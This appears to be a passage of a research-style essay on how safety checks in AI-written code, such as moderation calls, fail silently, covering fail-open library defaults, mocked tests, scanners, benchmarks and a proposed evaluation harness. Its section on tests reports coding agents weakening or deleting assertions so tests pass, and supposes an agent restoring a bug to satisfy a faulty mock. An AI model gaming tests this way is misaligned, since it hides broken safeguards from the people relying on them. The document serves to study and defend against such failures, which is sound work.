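OpenAI's Guardrails library also fails open by default. If a check cannot run, for example because its configuration contains an invalid model name, the library continues and reports that the check found no violation. That check would then approve every message until somebody corrected the name. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe mode", although engineers normally use "fail-safe" for the opposite behaviour, as with a railway signal that turns red when it breaks. Developers who want the library to raise an exception instead have to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True`.

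Other sample code handles errors well. When a developer requests moderation scores together with a generated answer, the result can contain an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's Python and JavaScript samples check for this error and raise an exception before they read the verdict. If an assistant shortened the JavaScript sample by removing this check, the code would fail silently, because it would treat a missing verdict as harmless.

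The first sample in OpenAI's *Quickstart* catches the exception `GuardrailTripwireTriggered` but never imports that name. Python looks the name up only when an exception occurs, so the sample runs normally with its test message, "Hello world". When a check blocks something, the program crashes with an unrelated error. The crash still keeps the answer from the user, but anyone who copied the sample and tested it only with messages that pass the checks would not know that the refusal does not work.

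### Settings that changed

Google's Gemini models have adjustable filters for categories such as harassment and hate speech. *Safety settings*, Google's current guide, states that the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. An earlier version of the guide had conflicting descriptions of the default. One passage stated that the filters block content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, while another stated that newer stable models block nothing by default and other models block at the medium level.

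A developer who relied on the default with an older model can therefore lose the filters by changing only the model's name. The new model answers normally, but with the filters off, its response does not include safety metadata, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Google leaves the filters off by default because it considers the models safe enough by themselves for most uses. Its protections against the worst content, such as material that endangers children, always stay on. The change probably matters little for a coding tool and more for a homework helper for ten-year-olds.

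The names also changed from `category` and `HARM_CATEGORY_HATE_SPEECH` in the older guide to `type` and `hate_speech` in the current one. The older interface returned a blocked answer as a normal response with the finish reason `SAFETY`, while the newer one returns an error. This change to errors is fairly safe, because a program that doesn't handle the error will usually crash before it shows anything.

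Old instructions also remain online. Educative's *Understanding OpenAI's Moderation API* still teaches the old call `openai.Moderation.create`. Microsoft's sample for reading filter results requests a preview version of the API from March 2024, although the same guide recommends a stable version for production.

Switching classifiers can also change what a verdict means. Many developers run a guard model, a language model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models compared in *AprielGuard* (2025), has a third label, "controversial". A program that blocks only "unsafe" messages will let the controversial ones through, and perhaps nobody decided that it should.

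### How far the analogy with security code goes

The documentation shows where a coding assistant could go wrong, but not how often assistants do. The reason to expect frequent mistakes is an argument by analogy:

1. Coding assistants repeat common flawed patterns, such as the insecure file server and outdated API calls.
2. Sample code for checks on AI systems is young and changes quickly.
3. These checks fail invisibly in normal use, so neither the agent nor the owner notices.
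4. Ineffective checks on AI systems are therefore probably common.

One objection to the first premise is that assistants have little old code to copy. The file server snippet had more than a decade to spread through tutorials and student projects, while many of these libraries are only a few years old. With fewer bad examples to copy, a model might rely more on the providers' samples, some of which handle errors properly.

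This objection counts against the idea that assistants copy specific examples, but many of the faults above could arise without one. Returning "harmless" from a broad error handler and adding a message to a list before doing anything else with it are both habits from ordinary programming. An assistant that writes the shortest program that works for polite users would also produce most of these faults. The first premise is more convincing when it includes these causes, although the file server experiments could not distinguish copying from brevity.

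One objection to the second premise is that agents can read current documentation. NVIDIA and OpenAI now publish plain-text versions of their guides with an index for language models, and NVIDIA runs a server that lets Claude Code and similar agents consult its documentation directly. An agent that reads the current Gemini guide will use the right names.

Reading the documentation helps less when the defaults are permissive. An agent that follows NVIDIA's tutorial exactly will write code that shows users each chunk of output before checking it. To avoid this, the agent has to understand what the setting does and ask whether it suits the application. It also has to read the documentation to begin with, and it has little reason to do so when the code runs without errors.

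The third premise is partly wrong, because libraries often raise errors. OpenAI's client raises an exception when the moderation service is unavailable. Microsoft's service rejects a request that names a nonexistent filter policy. NVIDIA's toolkit raises an error when asked to stream an answer if the developer has configured output checks but not enabled streaming for them. An agent would notice all of these errors and probably fix them.

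Fixing the error may still leave the check weak. NVIDIA's error message suggests either enabling streaming for output checks or using a function that doesn't stream. Enabling streaming clears the error and keeps answers fast, but the default setting then shows text before checking it. In other products, developers have to turn strict checking on. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*, for example, describes an optional setting that turns every filtered response into an error, even if the provider returned part of the text.

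The analogy is also a poor guide to harm, because a broken moderation call may do less damage than a broken path check. Most chatbots run on models that refuse many dangerous requests without any filter, whereas a file server can't recognise a dangerous request on its own. The model's refusals also make the fault harder to find, because a tester who sends an obviously harmful message gets a refusal whether or not the moderation call works.

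The argument gives reason to expect these faults regularly in AI-written applications, but not to estimate what percentage have them. The 95% failure rate for file servers can't be assumed to apply here, because it came from older chatbots that nobody had asked for a check, whereas developers who want moderation usually ask for it by name.

### Services that fail without an error

A check can also fail because the service behind it returns a wrong or empty result that looks like a success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies how AI agents deal with such results. The researchers first sent 15 public research databases requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a filter with a slightly wrong name. Eleven accepted at least one mistake without reporting an error, for example by ignoring the filter and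 counting every record. One count was 691 times too large.

The researchers then built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many of them met two or three conditions. They made the catalogue return wrong counts with no sign of an error. To detect this, their software, SilentGuard, sends extra queries whose answers have to add up. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, 30 of them from livers. A working catalogue satisfies

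count(human, liver) + count(human, not liver) = count(human),

because 30 + 90 = 120. If the catalogue ignores the condition about livers, it returns 120 for all three queries, and 120 + 120 is not 120.

SilentGuard runs in the harness, the ordinary software that carries out an agent's tool calls. If a count fails the test twice, the harness withholds it from the agent. The table shows averages for seven open models when the catalogue was faulty.

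| What protected the agent | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Advice from a second model that saw the test results | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
| A warning, plus permission to give no number | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard withheld the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

A warning without that permission left 70.1% of the answers wrong. Many agents mentioned the warning but still reported the number. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

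The improvement came almost entirely from the agents declining to answer, since they gave fewer correct counts than before. It also applies only to faults that the extra queries can expose. On six other kinds of fault, which the researchers tested without a model, 24.5% of the results were still wrong.

The study did not test moderation, so its 74% figure does not estimate how often moderation checks fail. Its agents had to decide whether to believe a number, whereas in a typical chatbot ordinary code reads the moderation verdict. The results are more relevant to an agent that calls a moderation tool itself and then decides what to do. They suggest that such an agent might continue even after a warning, and that the surrounding software should make the decision instead.

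An empty verdict is easier to handle than a false count, because the program can see that something is missing. It only has to treat anything other than a clear "not flagged" as a reason to stop:

```python
def is_harmful(text):
    verdict = client.moderations.create(
        model="omni-moderation-latest", input=text)
    return verdict.results[0].flagged is not False
```

If the list of results is empty, Python raises an error and the chatbot sends no reply. If the verdict is empty, the function returns true and the chatbot refuses.

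This code does not help if the service returns a well-formed "not flagged" for everything. The counting test has no direct equivalent here, because verdicts on different messages don't have to add up, but another of the researchers' tests can be adapted. That test changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes too, and it caught 26 of the 28 filter names that the real databases had ignored. A chatbot could similarly send the moderation service a message that the service has flagged before, and stop answering if the service doesn't flag it again.

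That would detect a service that has stopped working, but not one that has always been inaccurate. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guard models on 13 datasets and found that, on average, they missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged. The paper also notes that privacy rules often prevent operators from reading users' messages. Those operators can see that the filter rarely blocks anything, but they can't tell whether this is because the users are harmless, the model misses harmful messages, or the program ignores the model's verdicts.

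## Why tests, scanners and reviewers miss ineffective checks

Before releasing a program, a careful team tests it, scans the code for flaws and has somebody review it. An ineffective check can still get through, because the team can do all three without ever trying what the check is supposed to stop.

### Tests without attacks

Functional tests usually give a program acceptable input, such as the correct password on a login page or a request to a chatbot for a recipe. A check that never blocks anything passes all of these tests, while one that blocks too much soon fails. An agent that edits code until the tests pass is therefore corrected only when a check is too strict.

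In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network programs inside Claude Code, then attacked the programs. One task was to reassemble data that arrives in fragments. An attacker can send overlapping fragments, which different programs may reassemble differently, so a safe program discards the whole message.

In one setting, the models could run a few functional tests and repair any failures. Kimi-2.6 wrote three reassembly programs this way, and all three passed every public test. Yet 8 of 9 attacks succeeded against each of the first two programs, as did 6 of the 7 attacks with a clear result against the third. The programs sorted and joined the fragments but had no code for overlaps, although the instructions included a rule about them. The overlap check was missing rather than ineffective, but the tests would have passed either way.

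Kimi-2.6 was an extreme case, since no attack succeeded against the median model's reassembly programs in the same setting. The results were worse for programs that look up internet addresses. One defence against forged answers is to mix capital and small letters at random in each query and reject any answer that does not repeat the same pattern. All 42 programs written with the fullest instructions lacked this defence but passed their public tests. They converted the name in the answer to small letters before comparing it, which discards the pattern. The omission is understandable because the security specification had not asked for the defence, but a reader could easily mistake the comparison of names for the missing check.

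Li and colleagues also suggest that test feedback can make a program less secure. When MiniMax-2.5 could run tests on a program that forwards web requests, 42% of attacks succeeded, up from 25%. With four attacks on each of three programs, that is five successes out of 12 instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance.

### A test that replaces the check

Programmers often use mocks in tests. A mock replaces a real component and returns a prearranged answer. Mocking a moderation service makes sense because the real one is slower, needs an access key and may be unavailable.

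Suppose the chatbot is in a file called `chatbot.py` and has the fault described earlier, where `is_harmful` looks for `flagged` in the response as a whole instead of inside the results. An assistant might write this test for it:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace
from unittest.mock import patch
from chatbot import answer

def test_refuses_harmful_message():
    verdict = SimpleNamespace(flagged=True)
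    with patch("chatbot.client") as client:
        client.moderations.create.return_value = verdict
        assert answer("any text") == "Sorry, I can't answer that."
```

During the test, `patch` replaces the connection to OpenAI with a mock. The mock returns a response with `flagged` at the top level, which the real service never does. The faulty code reads `True` there and refuses the message, so the test passes. With the real service, the same code answers every harmful message.

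An assistant that misremembers the response format is likely to make the same mistake in the code and in the mock. If somebody then corrects `is_harmful`, the test fails because the mock response has no `results` field, and an agent might restore the mistake to make the test pass again.

Some mocks improve a test of a safety check. For example, replacing `generate_reply` with a mock is a simple way to record whether the guarded action happened. A mock is a problem when it replaces the check itself, or a service whose answer the check has to interpret.

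*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

Part of this gap reflects differences between projects. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% for agents and 28% for others. The true gap could be larger, because they identified agents by name in the commit records, so AI-written code that didn't name an agent counted as human. They detected mocks by searching for words such as "mock" and "stub", and did not judge whether each mock was appropriate. The study is good evidence that agents use somewhat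 more mocks, but it does not show how often a mock hides a broken safety check.

Agents also weaken tests. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 165 test suites from real Java and Python projects, removed the mocks and the related assertions (the lines that decide whether a test passes), and had models and agents write them again. In one suite, the original test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once". The test passed but, unlike the original, could not detect an extra third call.

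In a test of a safety check, the most important assertion is often that something never happened, for example that the chatbot never called `generate_reply`. If an agent deletes that assertion, the test passes whether or not the check works. Ning and colleagues analysed the agents' failures by hand and found missing assertions in more than 44% of the failures in each language.

The researchers then added faults that the original assertions could detect, such as a duplicated or forbidden call, to the programs. They counted how many of these faults the rewritten tests caught, using only test suites that ran and passed on the correct program.

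| Who rewrote the tests | Faults caught, Java | Faults caught, Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro alone | 69% | 98% |
| Three agents running the same model | 60% to 71% | 70% to 90% |

The Python results support the researchers' explanation that agents weaken or remove assertions to make tests pass. The Java comparison is less informative because DeepSeek on its own produced a passing suite for only 44% of the Java tasks, probably the easier ones.

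### What line coverage proves

Many teams also measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during tests. The mocked test above and a second test for a harmless message together run every line of `answer` and `is_harmful`, even though the check does not work.

Test coverage shows only which lines ran. It can reveal a gap, because if the line that returns the refusal never ran, no test has triggered a refusal. But even high coverage does not show that a test verified the outcome or that the check received a realistic verdict.

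Ning and colleagues give an example from MyBatis, a Java database library. The original test checks that the code makes one call and does not make another. The generated test runs the same code but omits the second check. Both tests pass on the correct program. When the researchers added the forbidden call, only the original test failed, though both ran the faulty line.

Line coverage can count a check that did not run. In the earlier example, the line `if settings.moderation_enabled and is_harmful(message):` never calls `is_harmful` when the setting is false, because Python skips the second half of the condition. The line still counts as covered. A single test of the voice function also covers its only line, even though voice messages bypass the check. A missing check has no lines, so its absence does not lower the coverage figure.

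### Scanners that search for a safeguard

Scanners can check code that has no good tests. The simplest ones search the text for patterns, such as `moderations.create`. A scanner that treats this call as proof of moderation would pass a chatbot that misreads the verdict, one that only logs it, one that ignores attached documents and one that fails open.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* includes a test of such a scorer. Its authors work for Vanta, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in how companies check their code. They checked 16 AI-written programs and configurations against SOC 2, a standard auditors use to assess how a company protects its customers' data. This required 216 yes-or-no judgments, such as whether stored files are encrypted.

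A pattern scorer and a language model that read the code for its meaning each made all 216 judgments. The language model was not given the name of the model that wrote the code, the prompt or the pattern scorer's judgments. The two disagreed on 27 judgments, and the pattern scorer gave the lower score in 21 of them. The pattern scorer credited 157 safeguards, the language model 172 and the human reviewers 169.

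The pattern scorer mostly made the code look worse than it was. In one case, the code refused to open a database to `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address on the internet. The scorer found `0.0.0.0/0` in the code and reported an open database. It also missed safeguards whose value was set through a variable instead of directly in the line.

A false pass is more dangerous here than a false alarm, and the scorer produced at least one. It passed the database configuration mentioned earlier that discards its data outside production. The scorer looked for a setting with the literal value `true`, but the code calculated the value from a condition:

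```hcl
skip_final_snapshot = !local.is_prod
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the value is `true` everywhere except in production. This configuration came from a later batch, in which the reviewers also rechecked the items that the scorer had passed. For the first 16 programs, they had focused on the items it had failed, so the number of false passes among the 216 judgments is unknown. It can't be worked out from the 27 disagreements, because both scorers may have passed the same broken safeguard.

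A scanner's findings also depend on its list of flaws to look for. The study's first list contained four insecure acts, such as writing a password into the code. The scorer raised ten alarms over 16 programs, and all ten were false. After reading the code, the researchers added five more kinds of flaw and searched the same files again. This second search found a debugging console that let outsiders run code, a download page with no access check, and a page that returned every user's name and email address.

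The authors did not test commercial scanners, some of which examine the final configuration instead of the source text. More sophisticated tools also miss flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL, which analyses how data moves through a program, reported none of 90 vulnerabilities that the researchers had proved mathematically in AI-written code. The researchers chose flaws that their own method could prove, so this is not CodeQL's general miss rate. In *SecDrift* (2026), two people reviewed 90 AI-written programs from six categories of flaw in which scanners had reported nothing. Some were vulnerable, especially to cross-site scripting or through weak cryptography. The reviewers disagreed about 15 of the 90, mostly in those two categories, so whether a program is vulnerable is not always obvious to people either.

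### Reviewers

A reviewer can notice that a check's result is only logged, or that a new route has no access check. But an ineffective check is especially likely to reassure a reader, because it has a sensible name and appears where a working check would.

Automatic reviewers have a mixed record. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) gave Copilot's review feature code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and typing errors. *Broken by Default* reports a better result. Researchers returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Models can therefore often recognise flaws in code they have just written. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%,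 and the result does not show whether the models' warnings are reliable.

Researchers have studied overconfidence among users of coding assistants since the first generation of these tools. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Perry and colleagues with five security-related programming tasks. Participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote more secure code. The assistant was far weaker than current agents, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

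Other studies suggest that overconfidence is only part of the problem. The same paper summarises research on how people use AI assistants for security-related work, from writing code to analysing threats. Developers distrusted the security of the assistants' output but rarely found problems in it. There may have been few problems to find, or the developers may not have recognised them, since a reviewer can distrust code without knowing where to look.

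*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers worked on security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, particularly on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. This corrects the older finding, because it means a team cannot assume its own programmers would have written a sound check or would recognise an unsound one.

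In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 software engineers and watched them program with assistants. They concluded that engineers now think about security mainly when they review code and less when they write it. Someone writing an access check has to decide which routes need it, but a reviewer who sees a finished check on one route may never ask about the others. Fifteen people are too few to show how common this shift in attention is, but it is a plausible result of letting an agent write the first version.

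### Eight weeks of silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs, which performs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a messaging app. Claude helped to write the software and analyse its failures. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its rules and settings, Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something failed while the automatic indicators reported no problem. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

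Most of the incidents did not involve safety checks in the sense used here, but several followed the same pattern. In one, an automatic tool added validation code to eight scripts without importing a Python module the code needed, so the code raised an error in every script. The surrounding error handler failed open and skipped the validation each time, but every test and syntax check passed.

Another fault was in the checking system itself. It read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. In simplified form:

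```python
exec(check.get("code", ""))
```

`exec` runs text as Python code. If the field is absent, the text is empty, so Python does nothing and raises no error. The system counted this as a pass, so for months the 67 checks ran without checking anything.

In a third incident, a component looked for a file in three places, but the file was somewhere else on the live system. The component fell back to an unfiltered mode and stayed in it for five days. The tests passed throughout because they put the file where the programmer had wrongly expected it to be. The program logged the fallback, but nobody noticed the entry.

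According to Wu, the failures that lasted longest were in the connections between components and between the program and the computer it ran on, not in the most complicated code. No tests covered those connections. One backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had blocked it. The problem took weeks to diagnose, partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

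People reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, for example because a daily summary looked shallow. Tests discovered almost none, but that figure is misleading because Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic checks. The record shows how long a fault can last when tests miss it, but not how often tests miss faults. It covers a single system, and Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

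The 70% figure is discouraging for safety checks. Users can see that a summary is poor, but a chatbot with broken moderation still answers normal questions normally, so someone reading its output would notice the problem only after a user had sent a harmful message.

### When ordinary testing works

Testing can still catch ineffective checks. Most of the examples above involve tests that did not attempt the forbidden action or that ran in an artificial environment. Established methods avoid both problems and are effective when teams use them.

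An adversarial test sends the program something it should refuse. A single request for `/../../etc/passwd`, sent with a tool that, unlike a browser, does not simplify the address, would have exposed the flaw in the old file server. To make sure their tests were sound, Li and colleagues wrote a secure version of each program in which they could switch off every check separately. Each attack had to fail against the complete version and succeed once they switched off the check it targeted. If one of these attacks succeeds against a generated program, the researchers know which protection is missing. Wu similarly breaks a rule on purpose to see whether the check raises an alarm, and found the 67 empty checks when one of these deliberate violations raised none.

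An integration test runs several real components together. If a test sends the chatbot one message that the real moderation service flags, it will expose the misread field that the mocked test misses. These tests are slower and can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a network fault, so a team might run them nightly instead of after each change. They still cover only the routes and conditions that somebody thought to include.

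Tests are also good at preventing an old fault from returning. Wu examined 15 of the incidents and found that the automatic checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. A team that has found an unmoderated voice route can therefore protect itself well against the same mistake, but its new checks may not catch a different one.

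Companies can also apply automatic rules at release. The Vanta study points out that such rules can reject unencrypted storage or a database without a final backup, because both are visible in the configuration. They cannot detect that a download page should have checked who owns a document. Three of the four serious flaws in that study were in application code, where such rules could not catch them.

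Staged deployment means releasing a new version to a small share of users first. It can reveal a broken check if the team compares how often the old and new versions refuse something. Suppose a working chatbot refuses a share *r* of messages. The chance that it refuses none of *n* messages is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a check normally refuses 1% of messages, the chance that it refuses none of 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, so a new version that refuses none is almost certainly broken. If it normally refuses one message in 10,000, a working version would refuse none of the 1,000 about 90% of the time. The team would need roughly 30,000 messages before zero refusals would be strong evidence of a fault. Staged deployment therefore works best for checks that block something every day and worst for those that guard against rare but serious harm. It also requires an earlier version that worked, which a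 newly built application does not have.

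## Evaluations that could detect safety code that never runs

Evaluators of coding assistants have an advantage over teams testing their own products because they choose the application, so they can list in advance the actions that need a check and attack each one. Several benchmarks use this advantage to measure how often assistants write insecure code. The four below don't report how often a check is present but ineffective, but their methods provide much of what is needed to measure it.

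### What current benchmarks detect

In BaxBench, a model is given a specification and must write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. The benchmark runs each program in an isolated container and counts it as correct and secure if it passes functional tests and then withstands every attack. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on all 28 scenarios in one web framework. With the benchmark's basic prompt, the model wrote 26 working programs, and 17 of those withstood the attacks.

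SusVibes uses mistakes that programmers really made. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected repairs of vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects, went back to the version before each repair and deleted the vulnerable feature. A coding agent then has to write the feature again from a description that does not mention security. Each of the 186 tasks has hidden functional and security tests. A task is valid only if the tests give these results on three versions of the project:

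| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

The middle row shows that the security tests detect flaws the functional tests miss. In one task, the agent has to write the password-checking function for Django, a Python web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every check takes about the same time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately for those accounts. Its answers were correct, but an attacker could use the time difference to work out which usernames exist. Overall, that agent wrote working features in 57.0% of the tasks and secure ones in 11.8%.

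Newer models do better. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, extends SusVibes and tracks current assistants. In later results from the company, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and secure code for 37.4%, so more than half of its working patches still had the flaw.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair 353 projects with planted vulnerabilities. AI agents built the projects, and the assistant being tested must find and fix the vulnerabilities without seeing the attacks in the grader. The team also tests that the grader gives a secure reference version 100 points, and no more than 80 when any one of the listed flaws is put back. The best assistant fully repaired 28.33% of the projects. The team chose tasks at the difficulty that best separates one agent from another,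 so this figure does not estimate everyday performance. Security experts judged 8 of 100 patches that had passed the tests to be incomplete, so even a tested grader makes mistakes.

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asks for short programs that match a plain-language description. A language model then judges their security from the code, the output and a record of which lines ran. The paper gives an example of why the output alone is not enough. Two programs receive a forbidden file path, and both return nothing and exit normally. Only the record of the run shows that one rejected the path while the other tried to open the file and failed.

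Patir and colleagues also read 60 failed cases, half from models and half from agents. Ten of these failed to control input, and nine of the ten included a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, that did not cover the attack. Ten cases are too few for an estimate, and a guard that stops some attacks is closer to a weak check than to one that never runs. Still, these cases suggest that ineffective checks could make up a large share of the failures these benchmarks count. The scores cannot confirm this, because a successful attack lowers the score equally whether the check is missing, unreached or misread.

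### How a program can pass without protection

Farinha's study, from October 2026, also describes several ways a benchmark can mislead. BaxBench runs only one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 types of weakness in total. A program can therefore get full marks without most of the checks it needs, and it gets no credit for checks beyond those tested. Farinha searched the text of 84 generated programs and found request limits in 16 and login lockouts in five. Like the pattern scorers, this search can show that a control is present but not whether it works.

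A judge that reads code can make a similar mistake. In two of the 59 DualGauge tasks that Farinha ran, the program did not run under the test, yet the judge read the code and marked every security test as passed. Farinha's judge was GPT-4o, which the original study did not use. Patir and colleagues had compared their own judge with human labels on 307 cases and found good agreement, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.895 out of 1. But a judge that agrees well with humans on average can still make this error. The simplest protection is a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that a program cannot pass if it did not run.

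In another DualGauge task, the model has to write a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. One security test requests the 10<sup>15</sup>th number, which a simple loop would take years to reach. One version of the program rejected any request above 100,000 and finished in 190 milliseconds. The other had no limit and ran until the benchmark stopped it after 60 seconds. The judge passed both. This comparison is in effect a removal test of the benchmark, and it shows that the score did not depend on the safeguard.

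A percentage that leaves out programs whose tests ended without a result may describe an unrepresentative sample of the code. In BaxBench's login scenario, one program rejected requests with unexpected fields, and the functional test's request included such a field. One of the security tests needed to log in with the same data, so it could not finish. Of the 28 programs that the model wrote from stricter security requirements, 10 could not be fully assessed, compared with 5 from the basic prompt.

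Farinha designed the experiment's security requirements and has an interest in showing that benchmarks undervalue stricter code. The examples are still convincing because they are individual programs whose code and verdicts Farinha has published.

### A proposed test for a moderation check

An evaluation of safety checks on AI systems could combine the hidden attacks from these benchmarks with a record of what the program did. Nobody appears to have published such an evaluation, so the following design is a proposal.

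The evaluator starts with a working chatbot that accepts typed messages, voice messages and documents but has no moderation. The coding assistant receives an ordinary request, such as "Use OpenAI's moderation service so that the chatbot doesn't answer harmful messages". It can edit the code, run commands and write its own tests, but it never sees the evaluator's hidden tests. Before the trial, the evaluator writes one correct solution and several broken ones, each violating one of the six conditions for a working check. The hidden tests must accept the correct solution and reject every broken one.

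**Replace the service.** A recording stand-in is a small server that answers like the real moderation service and keeps a log. A second one takes the place of the language model that writes the replies. In simplified form:

```python
def moderations(request):
    text = str(request["input"])
    flagged = any(sentence in text for sentence in HARMFUL)
    log.append(("verdict", text, flagged))
    return {"id": "test", "model": request.get("model"),
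            "results": [{"flagged": flagged}]}

def generate(request):
    log.append(("reply", str(request)))
    return "Test reply"
```

`HARMFUL` is a list of sentences that the real service has flagged. The harness (the software that runs the evaluation) redirects the chatbot's requests to this server without changing the chatbot's code, so the real client library and the assistant's code for reading the verdict both run. The evaluator copies the stand-in's format from real responses, including the fields that this sketch leaves out, whereas the mock described earlier depended on the assistant's memory.

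**Send messages by every route.** The harness sends harmful and harmless text as typed messages, as recordings and inside documents. It also sends a harmful message followed by "Please do what I asked", to find a chatbot that keeps refused messages in its history. The order of the log entries then narrows down the fault:

| Log after a harmful message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A reply and no verdict | The check is missing or unreached |
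| A verdict on part of the text, then a reply | The check examines the wrong data |
| A "flagged" verdict, then a reply | The program misreads or ignores the verdict |
| A reply, then a verdict | The check comes too late |
| A "flagged" verdict and no reply | The check works on this route |

The fourth pattern is harmless if the program generates a reply early but holds it back until the verdict arrives, so the harness should also record what the user receives.

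**Make the service fail.** Engineers call this fault injection. The harness repeats the messages under four faults:

| Fault | What the stand-in does | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out | Accepts the request and never answers | An error handler that returns "harmless" |
| Error | Returns a server error | Code that reads a verdict without checking for an error |
| Empty reply | Reports success but sends no results | Code that finds nothing flagged in an empty list |
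| Retired model | Rejects the name of the moderation model | Code that hides a permanent fault as if it were a brief outage |

The test needs more than one kind of fault, because a program may handle a time-out correctly and still treat an empty list as harmless. After each fault, the harness restores the service and sends another harmful message, because a program that switches moderation off after several errors might never switch it on again, much like the component in Wu's system that stayed in an unfiltered mode for five days.

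**Removing the check.** The stand-in now returns "not flagged" for everything. Harmful messages should get replies, and if they don't, something other than the service's verdict is blocking them, such as a list of forbidden words. The harness then edits the program to skip the check and runs the tests that the assistant wrote. If they all pass, someone could later delete the check without any test failing.

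**Changing the documentation.** To measure the effect of outdated instructions, the evaluator gives some runs an old guide and others the current one, keeping the model, application, request and surrounding code the same. The surrounding code matters because models tend to write outdated calls in outdated code. A change that raises no error is more informative, because the agent would probably fix an error like the one OpenAI's old moderation call raises. For example, the evaluator could invent a moderation service whose old and current guides differ only in the name of the "unsafe" verdict, as with the classifier described earlier. No model can remember an invented service from its training, so any difference between the groups comes from the guide or from chance.

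### Measures and a worked example

The results should show where the checks fail. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 programs and finds the following (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Result | Programs | Share of all 200 | Lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the moderation call | 180 | 90% | 20 missing checks |
| Reaches the call on every tested route | 150 | 75% | 30 unreached checks |
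| Also blocks the harmful input on every route | 130 | 65% | 20 checks that run but do not block |
| Also blocks it during an outage | 90 | 45% | 40 checks that fail open |

A program counts as blocking only if it also answers the harmless messages while the service is working. A text search would have passed 90% of the programs, but fewer than half met every condition.

Of the 180 checks that are present, 50 do not block the harmful input even when the service works, so

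share of present checks that are ineffective = (180 − 130) / 180 = 27.8%.

If programs that fail open also count as ineffective, the total is 90 of 180, or 50%. An evaluator should publish both figures, because the 40 programs that fail open protect people most of the time and need a different fix.

For a share *p* of *n* independent programs, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

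This gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points for the 50 out of 180, so the true share probably lies between 21% and 34%. The margin for the 65% blocking rate is 6.6 points.

The formula assumes that each program is a separate piece of evidence. That would be wrong if the evaluator had 20 applications and asked the same assistant for ten attempts at each, since repeated attempts often contain the same mistake. If *m* is the number of attempts per application and *r* the correlation between their results, the 200 programs are worth only about

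200 / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 36 programs, and the margin for the blocking rate grows to more than 15 points. It is better to use many applications with few attempts at each.

Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. If 100 programs were written using the old guide and 100 using the current one, the margin of error on the difference between their blocking rates would be about 13 percentage points. A smaller effect of outdated documentation could easily go unnoticed.

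Farinha's 84 BaxBench programs cost $33 to generate. At that rate, 200 programs would cost about $80. Building the applications and stand-ins will probably cost far more, because someone has to work out every route and confirm that the tests are fair.

### What mutation testing adds

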